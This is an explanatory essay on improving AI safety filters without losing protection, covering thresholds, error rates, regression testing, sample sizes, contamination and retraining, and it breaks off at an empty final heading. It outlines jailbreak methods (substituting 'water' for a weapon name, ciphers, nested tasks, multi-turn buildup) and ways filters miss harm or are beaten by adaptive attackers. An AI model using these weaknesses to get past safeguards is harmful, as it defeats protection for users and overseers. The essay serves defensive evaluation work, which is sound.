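# Improving AI safety filters without losing the protection they already give

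## What a safety filter does and how its errors are counted

A safety filter, or guardrail, is a model that reads what people send to a large language model and what the language model writes back, and labels each text harmful or harmless. The company that runs the service acts on the label, usually by blocking harmful text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all built such filters. Developers often retrain a filter to catch a new attack, cover another kind of harm or stop it from flagging harmless questions, but retraining can make it worse at something it did well. Until we decide how to count a filter's mistakes, it is hard to tell whether it can gain an ability and keep its old protection.

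### The path of a request

Suppose someone types a question into a chatbot. An input filter first scores the question for harmfulness. If the score is low, the main model starts to write an answer, and an output filter checks it, either when it is complete or while it is still appearing. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an output filter they built to protect Anthropic's models. It scores the answer after every token (a word or a piece of one) and cuts the answer off once a score passes a set limit.

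The second check is meant to catch harm that the question does not show. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on an early open filter from Meta, gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a model that tells him to steal one from the zoo. In the filter's training data, annotators judged 6,769 of the 13,997 prompts harmful, but 7,447 of the responses, so at least 678 harmless prompts drew a harmful response. The responses came from an internal model that sometimes cooperated and sometimes refused, so we can infer little from this figure about how often a finished product responds harmfully to a harmless prompt.

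After each check, the system passes the text, blocks it, or escalates it for a closer look. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes blocking. A classifier can stop a request before any output or halfway through an answer. The reply usually names the policy area concerned, such as cyber or biological harm, and the developer can arrange for another Claude model to try the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes escalation. In biology and self-harm, a small, fast filter picks out everything related to the subject, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner then compares that content with a detailed policy.

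Developers also train the main model itself to decline harmful requests. This training changes the same weights that the model uses to write code and help with homework. From outside, the model's refusals look much like the filter's. Anthropic's billing guide for its Fable 5 model says that both kinds return the same code, with an extra field identifying the classifier when one was responsible. However, either defence can fail without the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with jailbreaks, which are requests worded or disguised to make a safeguarded system answer what it should refuse. OpenAI ran these tests on the main model without the production safeguards, and notes that the results therefore cover only one layer. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, adding filters raised the share of jailbreaks that Claude refused from 14% to over 95%.

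A filter is also easier to change than refusal training. New refusal training changes the main model, which risks making it worse at its other tasks. A filter has only one job and is often a much smaller model. Inan and colleagues started from the smallest Llama 2 model and trained it for 500 steps on a single machine with eight graphics processors. A developer can retrain and replace a filter of that size without changing the main model, which makes frequent updates practical. Some filters take much more compute to run, however. OpenAI writes that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some launches.

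### From labelled examples to a verdict

Training starts from harm categories, each of which is a named kind of content with a guideline for what counts as harmful. Llama Guard had six: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm. When a person hints at harming themselves, Llama Guard's guideline counts any reply as harmful unless it points to health resources, even if the reply is supportive. Another company could reasonably choose a guideline that labels the same reply harmless.

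People or other language models next label a large number of examples. Meta's red team (staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses) labelled every prompt and response, and the researchers used three quarters of the data for training and the rest for testing. Training adjusts the filter's weights until its output agrees with the labels. In what OpenAI calls the traditional approach, the filter learns the policy only from the labelled examples, without being given the written version, so a new policy means retraining. Llama Guard instead takes the guidelines as input along with the text it judges, in both training and use. Inan and colleagues report success with putting new policies into its prompt without retraining.

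The examples also cover the categories very unevenly. Llama Guard's data held 3,915 prompts on criminal planning and 89 on self-harm. A random quarter of the self-harm prompts is about 22, so a single mistake would change the measured result for that category by over four percentage points. An update could remove much of the filter's protection against self-harm prompts without visibly changing the overall figures. Wrong labels may be a smaller problem, since *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small filter still classified well when a large fraction of its training labels were corrupt.

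What comes out of most filters is a number. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word, and the probability of that first word serves as the score. A threshold turns the score into a verdict. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write the rule for an answer *y*, with risk score *S*(*y*) and threshold *τ*, as follows:

*G*(*y*) = *y* if *S*(*y*) ≤ *τ*, and nothing otherwise.

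In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), the operator can set *τ* to any value between 0 and 1. A filter that outputs only a text label, with no usable probability, has no such setting to adjust.

One common way to choose *τ* is to limit the share of harmless texts the filter may flag. *DecipherGuard* (2025) does this for a simple filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model (garbled attack strings tend to score high). The researchers scored a set of safe prompts, looked for the threshold that kept wrong flags within a limit such as 1%, and arrived at 106. Limits for a live product can be much tighter. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated one of their filters to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats.

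### Counting the errors

A filter can miss something harmful or flag something harmless. Take a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and suppose that it gives these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The detection rate (also known as recall, or the true-positive rate) is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 5 of 1,000, or 0.5%. Precision starts from the flags instead: of the 955 flagged items, 950 were harmful, which gives 99.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate,

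F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate),

and on a scale of 0 to 100 it comes to 97.2 here. A harmonic mean lies nearer to the lower of its two parts, so a filter with one very weak side cannot score well. Papers on filters like F1 because it is a single number.

Half of the requests in that test were harmful, but the share in real traffic is far smaller. If the same filter, with the same threshold, screens one million requests of which 100 are harmful, it catches 95 of them and misses 5. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is about 5,000. If every flag leads to a block, the service turns away more than fifty harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. Precision drops from 99.5% to 1.9%, and F1 from 97.2 to 3.7, only because harmful requests are rarer. For even half of the flags to be correct at this detection rate, the false-positive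 rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless request in ten thousand.

The figure of 100 harmful requests in a million is an assumption, and a company can't easily replace it with a true figure because nobody sees the harmful requests that slipped through. Without labelling requests, a company can still observe the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that the filter flags. In the example it is 0.51%, and almost all the flagged requests are harmless. When harm is this rare, the flag rate is a fair estimate of the false-positive rate, but a company can learn almost nothing from it about how much of the harmful traffic the filter catches.

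The counts also don't show which error is worse. Missing five requests for help with a nerve agent might matter more than irritating 5,000 users by wrongly blocking their requests, but missing five insults surely would not.

The false-positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless requests are in the test. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tested filters on legitimate legal and compliance questions full of alarming words, such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime under a given article. One model flagged 85 of 238 such questions (35.7%) and another flagged 215 (90.3%). Neither model was trained for the task, and the benchmark is designed to provoke this error, so these figures should not be applied to ordinary traffic. They do show how a low average can hide a high error rate for users such as lawyers or security researchers, whose routine questions often resemble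 harmful ones.

False positive rates also seem to differ between harm categories. Anthropic charges for refusals that come before any output in three categories, including biology, because it measures few false positives there. It does not charge for such refusals in the cyber category.

### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

Lowering the threshold is an easy way to raise a filter's detection rate. Every text that scored above the old threshold also scores above the new one, so the filter still catches every harmful text it caught before, and some others. It also keeps all its false positives and usually adds more. Raising the threshold does the reverse. Improving the classifier changes the scores themselves, so that the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap less. The table below returns to the example of a million requests. The first row is the filter described above,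 and the other two use made-up rates.

| | Harmful caught (of 100) | Harmless blocked (of 999,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Same filter, lower threshold | 98 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Better classifier | 98 | about 2,000 | 4.7% |

The second and third rows look equally good if you read only the first column. A fair comparison therefore fixes the false-positive rate and measures how much each filter detects. The result can differ considerably from a comparison of F1 scores. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* compared a small filter that outputs only a label with a far larger one that writes out its reasoning first. The small filter was about as accurate overall and detected far more at a strict false-positive rate. The paper attributes this to polarized confidence in the larger filter, whose scores bunch at the extremes. If a filter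 gives its false positives the same high scores as its correct detections, no threshold can separate them.

Two filters can rank texts from least to most harmful equally well and still behave differently at the same threshold, because a score of 0.5 can mean different things in each. In a well-calibrated filter, a score's value matches the likelihood of harm, so about 90% of the texts that score 0.9 are harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that a new filter, LLaDA-Guard, is only competitive with existing filters at ranking but performs best at a fixed threshold, which the paper attributes to a more usable score. If a developer retrains a filter and keeps the old threshold, a rise in detection may mean that the new version is better, or only that it gives everything higher scores. The developer can distinguish the two only by comparing the false-positive rate on the same harmless requests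 before and after retraining.

Some changes to a filter seem able to reduce both errors at once. Kuamr and colleagues, who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, hypothesize that any attempt to let less harm through must reduce usefulness, cause more wrong refusals or add delay. This is close to true by definition for a single classifier with a movable threshold, but it looks too strong as a claim about every possible change. Cunningham and colleagues report a system that was harder to jailbreak than its predecessor and flagged less traffic, though this is a developer's account of its own product. *Safety Reconstructed* gives a smaller example, from a test that packs harmless prompts with words typical of attacks. Three older filters flagged more of the prompts as the number of such words grew, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none. A filter that never flags anything would also pass this test,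 so the result counts only alongside LLaDA-Guard's good detection on the other datasets.

### What developers add, and how a filter forgets

The abilities that developers try to add to a filter are fairly few in kind:

- Catching new attacks. In the public trial that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, one successful trick was to replace the name of a chemical weapon with "water".
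- Covering a new harm category, for example cyberattacks in a filter that so far knew only chemical weapons.
- Applying a new policy, where the subject stays the same and the line moves. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers written policies of this sort for younger users.
- Reading more languages. Anthropic translated its training examples for this reason, among others.
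- Judging images and sound. OpenAI (2025) describes real-time classifiers for text, images and audio, combined with human review, in its work against child sexual abuse material.
- Reasoning about a case before giving a verdict.
- Running at lower cost.
- Refusing fewer harmless requests.

Some of these conflict with each other. Reasoning lets a filter follow a policy it wasn't trained on, but OpenAI concedes that reasoning takes time and compute, and that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

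A subtler conflict is forgetting, in which training a model on something new makes it lose an ability it had. All of a filter's abilities share one set of weights, and training shifts those weights to suit the new examples, which can weaken the old abilities. A filter that learns to let lawyers ask about extremist slogans may begin to let extremists' requests through as well, and a test made up only of lawyers' questions would show only the improvement. A developer can detect this by running the filter's old tests again. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports doing this for the main model, GPT-6 Astra, with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

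## Setting limits on what may get worse, and testing for it

Before retraining a filter, a developer has to decide how much loss of its current performance is acceptable. If every improvement makes something else worse, the developer can only choose which losses to accept. But strict limits on every kind of loss make sense if some improvements do almost no harm elsewhere, and the developer can then reject any update that exceeds them.

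### Does every gain have a price?

Kumar and colleagues tested their hypothesis that letting less harm through always means making something else worse. They compared 22 configurations. Five were open filters, including Llama Guard, and five were commercial services, including some from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The other twelve used four general-purpose models as filters (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), each with a short instruction, a detailed one, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Two of the products came from Enkrypt AI, the researchers' employer.

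The researchers tested every configuration on five sets of attacks and five sets of mostly legitimate prompts, measuring delay and weighted F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless labels, weighted by the number of items with each label). Average delays ranged from about 0.04 seconds to almost 9. Claude with reasoning did very well on most of the attack sets and took about 8 seconds per prompt. Microsoft's service answered in 0.07 seconds and scored 100 on three of the legitimate sets, but only 1 on one of the attack sets. The researchers conclude that every gain on one measure brings a loss on another. They also write that the best attack detectors had elevated false-positive rates, but readers can't check this because the paper gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for any system.

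The conclusion doesn't follow from a comparison of different products at one time. In any given year the faster laptops tend to cost more, but next year's model can still be both faster and cheaper. The same caution applies to *SSP-Bench* (2026), which tested main models rather than filters and found a rank correlation of 0.836 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones that resemble them. A correlation that strong shows what developers usually end up with, but it doesn't rule out improving a particular model on both measures.

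The tables in Kumar and colleagues' paper contain a counterexample. Claude with reasoning beat Mistral with reasoning on all ten sets and was faster, so at least one of the 22 systems could have improved on everything the paper measured.

In these tables, the change from a short instruction to a detailed one most resembles an update, because the model stays the same. GPT-4o gained between 3 and 9 points on every attack set and lost between 0.3 and 1.6 points on every legitimate set, which fits the hypothesis. Gemini gained about as much on the attacks, but it lost at most 0.6 points on any legitimate set and gained 1.3 on one. Mistral lost 7 points on one legitimate set. The losses from roughly the same change varied widely between models, so a developer has to measure them for each update.

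### Comparing two versions item by item

Suppose the old version of a filter catches 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts and the new version catches 960. The new version may have caught ten more prompts and lost none. It may also have caught 45 more and lost 35 that the old version used to catch. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and the negative flip rate as

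negative flip rate = negative flips ÷ all test items.

The change in the error rate is the rate of negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) minus the rate of flips in the other direction, so the error rate can fall even when there are many negative flips. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that negative flips are common when developers update language classifiers, and recommends counting them on a regression set, a fixed group of important cases. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to inputs on which the old model withstood an attack and the new one doesn't. These papers concern classifiers in general, but their definitions apply to any classifier, including one used as a safety filter.

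To count flips later, a developer has to record the old version's results before training starts. The record should include the score and verdict for every test item, along with its harm category, attack type and language. Attack type matters because a filter can be much better at catching some attacks than others. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small filter that detected 95.9% of harmful prompts overall. At its default threshold of 0.25, the filter caught every example of two kinds of attack, but the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.03 for a third kind.

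The verdicts should come from the threshold that the live product uses. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped the main model for an updated release and left the probe and threshold alone. In the worst of 18 cases, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. It at least doubled in ten of the cases and fell by half or more in one. A developer who checked only AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, would have missed these changes because it never moved by more than 0.0058.

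This failure is at least easy to fix. In the nine cases of their first phase, Shire and Kim restored the false-positive rate by choosing a new threshold on stored harmless prompts, without new labels. Retraining can shift a filter's scores too, so it's worth keeping a stock of harmless prompts for resetting the threshold.

### Which harmless prompts to test

A regression set also needs near-boundary benign examples, which are harmless requests that share a topic or form with harmful ones. XSTest is a public collection of these, and OR-Bench is another collection with the same aim. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that uses "kill" to mean ending a computer process, and reports that its filter wrongly flagged 4.80% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

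Neither collection can replace a sample of real traffic. *PGuard* (2026) tested several variants of one filter on both. On XSTest and OR-Bench, one variant flagged an average of 6.12% of the harmless queries, and others flagged 13.63% to 15.35%. On benign traffic, the variants flagged 3.69% to 5.05% of text queries and no more than 0.60% of queries with images. An update could easily improve one of these figures and worsen another. If a developer trains a filter to let alarming words pass, its XSTest result should improve, but that is little evidence of how the filter will treat a long spreadsheet that a customer pastes in. The traffic sample should be drawn at random from everything users send. A sample of past complaints or blocked requests can't show new false positives, because it leaves out the requests that the old version let through.

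### Writing the acceptance rule first

An acceptance rule states which results an update must reach before it replaces the old version. For a filter that is to learn about cyberattacks, it might look like this, with made-up numbers:

- Detection of harmful cyber requests rises by at least 20 points.
- In every old harm category, attack type and language, the test rules out a loss of more than 2 points in detection.
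- The false-positive rate on real traffic stays below 0.1%.
- The share of near-boundary benign examples flagged rises by no more than 1 point.
- The average delay grows by no more than 10 milliseconds.

The limits needn't be the same for every type of harm. A developer might accept no measurable loss of protection on nerve agents but a loss of several points on insults. It's more important that the developer writes the limits down before training, because once there are a few dozen results to look at, it's easy to find some that improved and decide that those were the important ones.

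Sandoval and Topcu set such a rule in advance in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026). Their method leaves the filter's weights alone and adds a small correction layer, which reads the filter's internal state and reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. They simulated 100 episodes in which a new kind of harmful traffic appeared, and retrained the layer on a few hundred fresh labels each time. They accepted an update only if, compared with before the episode, detection fell by no more than 5 points and the share of safe items blocked rose by no more than 5 points. They reached an accepted update within the label budget in 79 of the 100 episodes.

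The main weakness of this test is its size. The researchers judged each update on 300 labelled items, and they report that detection measured this way has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the tolerance. If the standard error is 5 points, an update that truly loses 10 points of detection has about a 16% chance of showing a loss of 5 or less and passing. An update that loses nothing has about the same chance of failing. If a developer tries four updates that are all 10 points worse, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. The rule above therefore requires the test to *rule out* a loss of more than 2 points, meaning that the whole confidence interval must lie within the limit. This makes an update harder to accept on a small test, which gives the developer a reason to collect more items.

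A rule that only limits losses can also allow updates that achieve nothing. Detection improved in just 44 of the 79 accepted updates. Such a rule is reasonable when the aim is to repair a filter as traffic changes, but a developer who wants to add an ability should also require a minimum gain.

Sandoval and Topcu also fine-tuned the filter itself in one episode that the correction layer couldn't repair. Detection rose by an average of 6.3 points over five training runs, but in four of them the filter broke the limit on blocking safe items. After the researchers refitted the correction layer on top of the fine-tuned filter, all five versions passed on the same larger test. Besides rejecting a bad update, the rule showed which side still needed work. However, this was one episode with simulated traffic, and it's unknown whether the same remedy would work elsewhere.

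### How an average hides a loss

If a category makes up a share *w* of the harmful test items and its detection rate falls by *d* points, overall detection falls by *w* × *d*, which is small when the category is rare. GuardZoo, a test set from *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), has 10,647 harmful items that each belong to only one category. Of these, 70 concern child abuse and 2,259 concern hate speech and harassment. If a filter went from catching all 70 child abuse items to catching none, overall detection on the 10,647 items would fall by only 0.66 points. A gain of 3.1 points on hate speech and harassment would cancel that loss, so the developer would see no change in the average even though the filter had become useless against child abuse.

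One response is to use a macro average, which counts each category equally. This helps with rare categories, but it can still hide a loss. With fifteen categories, a one-point gain in each of fourteen cancels a fourteen-point loss in the last. In a real comparison by Mo and colleagues, specialist filters had a higher average F1 over five domains than a general filter of the same size (82.3 against 79.5), but scored almost 3 points lower on social harms.

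The acceptance rule therefore has to apply to each category separately, which creates a statistical problem. Fifteen categories in five languages make 75 groups. If the developer tests each group for a loss at the 5% level, an update that changes nothing will still appear to make about four of them worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compares ten filters in 45 pairs and addresses the same problem with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, leaving 0.11% for each pair.

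A stricter standard of proof suits a researcher who wants to avoid claiming differences that don't exist. It suits a developer looking for lost protection much less well, because more real losses go unnoticed. A sensible compromise is to treat the first round of testing as a search. The developer lists every group that seems to have got worse, collects new items for those groups only, and tests them again. Most chance losses will disappear in the second round, while most real ones will remain.

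### How many test items are enough

Suppose a filter makes no mistakes on *n* harmless prompts. Its true false-positive rate *p* could still be above zero, because the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If a filter makes no errors on 3,000 harmless prompts, the developer can conclude only that its error rate on such prompts is probably below 0.1%. At a million requests a day, that could still mean up to a thousand wrongly flagged requests. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 prompts without an error.

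XSTest has 250 harmless prompts. If a filter flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, and that bound would apply only to prompts of the same kind. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* reports a false-positive rate of 4.80%, which is 12 errors in 250, with a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 8.2%. XSTest can show that an update has made a filter much more likely to flag harmless prompts containing alarming words, but it's far too small to check a limit such as 0.1% on real traffic.

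It takes more prompts still to tell two low rates apart. Say the old version flags 0.05% of harmless prompts and the developer wants to notice if the new version flags 0.10%. If each version judges its own sample, the number of prompts needed per version is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The factor 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With these rates, *n* is about 47,000, and the developer would expect about 24 false positives from the old version and 47 from the new one. The result of even this large test therefore depends on a few dozen prompts.

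Both versions can judge the same prompts, and this usually reduces the number. Prompts on which the two agree say nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements count. This is the idea behind McNemar's test, which Young used to compare filters. The number of prompts needed is then about 7.85 × *q* ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)², where *q* is the share of prompts that the two versions judge differently. The more of the old version's false positives recur in the new version, the smaller *q* becomes:

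| Old false positives that recur | Prompts judged differently | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | about 47,000 |
| Half | 0.10% | about 31,000 |
| All | 0.05% | about 16,000 |

A developer with live traffic can test on this many prompts because hardly any of them need a human label. When the developer runs both versions on 47,000 real requests, the two together flag at most about 70 harmless ones. Someone has to read only the flagged requests to see which are really harmful, because a request that neither version flagged can't be a false positive.

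This shortcut doesn't work for detection. Under the earlier assumption of 100 harmful requests per million, 47,000 real requests contain about five harmful ones, so the developer needs a set of harmful examples that people have deliberately collected or written. Suppose that in one category the two versions disagree on 4% of the harmful items and neither is truly better. Ruling out a loss of more than 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, takes about 620 items. In GuardZoo, six of the fifteen categories have that many single-category items. The child abuse category has only 70, so even if a filter caught all of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. For categories with too few items, the developer can set a looser limit or pay for more examples, because the test can't reliably show that a 2-point limit has been met.

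### When the labels are in dispute

All of this arithmetic assumes that the labels are right. GuardZoo gives an idea of how often labels are open to dispute. Mo and colleagues had three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, relabel 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets. They accepted a label only if all three models agreed on whether the conversation was harmful and on exactly which categories it fell under. The models agreed on 20,133 conversations, or 62%. Human annotators decided the other 12,327, using the category definitions and standard examples.

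The 38% is too high an estimate of how often the models disagreed about whether a text was harmful, since two models could both call it harmful but choose different categories. The human labels probably improved the set, but the paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with each other. Annotators also didn't decide the cases on which all three models agreed, and three models can make the same mistake, particularly if they learned from similar data.

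A single judge model leaves more room for error. Sandoval and Topcu used one to apply their written policy, and it disagreed with the human labels on 7% to 8% of items in their two datasets. Some of these disagreements may come from human errors, or from annotators having a different policy in mind. Even so, the disagreement rate is larger than the 5-point tolerance in their acceptance rule. This matters less than it seems when the same labels apply to both versions of the filter, because items that get the same verdict from both versions don't affect the difference between them.

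When error rates are very low, wrong labels can make a better filter look worse. Suppose that 0.1% of the 47,000 prompts labeled harmless, or 47 prompts, are in fact harmful. If the old version misses them and the new version catches them, the test records 47 additional false positives. That is about twice the increase it was designed to detect, so the developer would reject the better version.

It helps to have people re-examine every item on which the two versions disagree, ideally without knowing which version gave which verdict. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a similar routine for real traffic. A stronger model judges each interaction without seeing the filter's verdict. An independent reviewer decides the cases where the two differ and also checks a sample of those where they agree. Without that sample, nobody would find the errors that the filter and the stronger model share.

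### Tests the filter may already have seen

Many developers train on public data, and many tests are public, so test prompts can end up in a filter's training data. A good result may then show only that the filter has memorized those prompts. This is especially misleading after an update, because a filter retrained on the old test's prompts will seem to have lost nothing, even if it now handles all similar prompts worse.

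Young tested ten public filters from companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba, using 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 that he wrote himself. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. One of IBM's filters had a gap of only 6.5 points. With 145 prompts the margin of error is about 8 points, so chance can't explain a gap of 57 points. Young suggests the cause is contamination, meaning that the public prompts were in the filter's training data. That could explain the gap, but the new prompts were also of a different kind. Nearly all of them were harmful and many were subtle, while the public ones included hundreds of ordinary harmless conversations. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test the filters on new prompts written in the same way as the public ones.

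*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even more extreme case, a detector that scored an F1 of 100 on a test that overlaps with public data and 0 on a test it hadn't seen. But the detector was built to catch prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and the second test consists of requests for harmful content. The 0 may therefore be due more to the choice of test than to memorization.

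There is better evidence for a related problem, which arises even when no test prompt appears in training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security firm Zenity, trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. Tested on unseen prompts from the same datasets, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 or higher. Fomin then left out each dataset in turn, trained on the rest, and tested on the one left out. The AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four main models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. Fomin attributes the drop to probes learning to recognize where a prompt comes from. If every prompt in one dataset is an attack and every prompt in another is an office email, the style of the text reveals the label. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, which shows that the prompts contain clues to their source that a probe could use.

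Mo and colleagues also kept two of their nine sources out of training. On the familiar sources, two fine-tuned filters had almost the same F1 for harmful content: Qwen3Guard scored 91.3 and Llama Guard 3 scored 90.5. On the two unfamiliar sources, Qwen3Guard fell to 36.9 and Llama Guard 3 to 66.1. Part of the fall may come from a different share of harmful items, which changes F1 by itself. But this can't explain the 29-point gap between the filters, since they judged the same items. The scores on the familiar sources would have given a developer little basis for choosing between them.

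A random split of individual prompts isn't enough for a regression set. The developer needs to hold back whole sources, and keep at least one set of prompts that it never publishes or trains on. *Persona Guardrail* applies the same principle to live traffic by keeping related conversations, near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign on the same side of the split. Otherwise the filter could learn from one variant and get credit for catching another that is nearly identical.

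### Attackers who adapt

A fixed jailbreak test is limited, even if it is private and well labelled, because it contains only attempts made earlier, usually against a different system. A real attacker can try something on the current filter, see that it fails, change it and try again. Fomin cites a 2025 paper in which Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks like this, and argued that fixed tests overstate robustness.

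A filter that stops 99% of the jailbreaks in a fixed test can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If the attacker makes 100 attempts and each has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent. If the filter detects what makes a request harmful, a hundred rewordings may all fail for the same reason. But an attacker who learns from each failure can have a better than 63% chance, and can then share whatever worked. The detection rate on a fixed test doesn't show which of these cases applies.

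Developers often retrain a filter because certain attacks got through, and they include those attacks in the training data. The new version then does well on them and perhaps on close variants, but it may not be harder to break in general. It may even be easier to break, if the training moved its errors to inputs the test doesn't cover.

To find out whether a new version of a filter is weaker than the old one, somebody has to attack the new version itself. Human testers can invent approaches that aren't on any list and build on partial successes. Automated attackers are less inventive but can make far more attempts, and a developer can repeat the same procedure on each version. For both, the useful measure is how many hours or attempts a success takes, rather than the share of attempts that the filter blocks. The comparison is fair only if the old version faces the same attackers for the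 same number of hours or attempts. Testers also get better with practice, so half of them should start with the new version. If everyone attacks the old version first, the new one will look weaker than it is.

The result still depends on the attackers' skill, and a filter that survives a hundred hours of attacks might still be broken in a thousand. Adaptive tests also take too much effort to run after every small change, while a fixed regression set is easy to rerun and shows exactly which items got worse. A developer therefore needs both, and can add each successful attack to the regression set, keeping some of its variants out of training so that the next version has to do more than recognize the original.

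## Retraining on old and new examples together

When an attack gets through, the developer has to teach the filter to catch it. Training only on examples of the new attack is quick but can cause forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, mixing old training examples with the new ones. If a weight change helps the filter catch the new attack but makes it miss older ones, training on the old examples counteracts that change during the same run. In the most thorough form of replay, the developer discards the old weights and trains a new filter on all the examples collected so far.

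### Learning from a few observed attacks

A developer often has only a handful of examples of a new attack to train on. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, asked a language model to write more. They used six types of jailbreak, including encoding a request in a cipher, nesting it inside another task, and leading up to it over several turns. From as little as one successful example of each type, the model wrote up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the imitations and an equal number of harmless chats. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed. Afterwards they reset the threshold so that the system refused as often as before.

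With one observed example per type, the success rate of new attacks of the same types fell by an average of 99.6%. The success rate of altered versions, such as those using a different cipher, fell by 93.6%. Only 1.3% of attacks succeeded after training on 1,000 imitations per type, compared with about 12% after training on repeated copies of the observed example. Automatically written text patterns also worked well against the original attacks, but much less well against the altered ones.

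Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly, but the harmless training examples and test queries came from the same public collection of chats, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have partly adapted to that collection. The collection had also been cleaned of inappropriate content, so it is a weak test of how the filter treats harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. The experiment is good evidence that a filter can learn a new attack quickly. It doesn't show whether the filter forgets old ones in the process, because the researchers didn't check whether the fine-tuned filter still caught the plain harmful requests it had caught before.

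Speed also helps only if the first successful attacks do limited harm. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work better when an attacker needs many exchanges with the model, because the developer then has time to close the gap. They warn against relying on it alone where a single answer could cause serious damage. Anthropic later made it one part of a larger defence to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes this defence, which combines making jailbreaks harder, detecting those that succeed, and improving the safeguards over time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) adds a last resort for attacks the developer can't stop, which is to restrict access to the model before the risk grows too high.

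Attacks also keep changing, so a developer has to keep retraining. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained it every week on all the data up to that point. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the original. Retraining worked equally well with the true labels and with labels predicted by the detector itself.

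This is encouraging for replay, but the data made the task easier. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates on one website, each filled in with different harmful requests, so the detector was repeatedly given templates it had already been trained on. It caught 9% and 12% of the prompts from two kinds of automated attack that weren't in the data.

### One round at Sangfor

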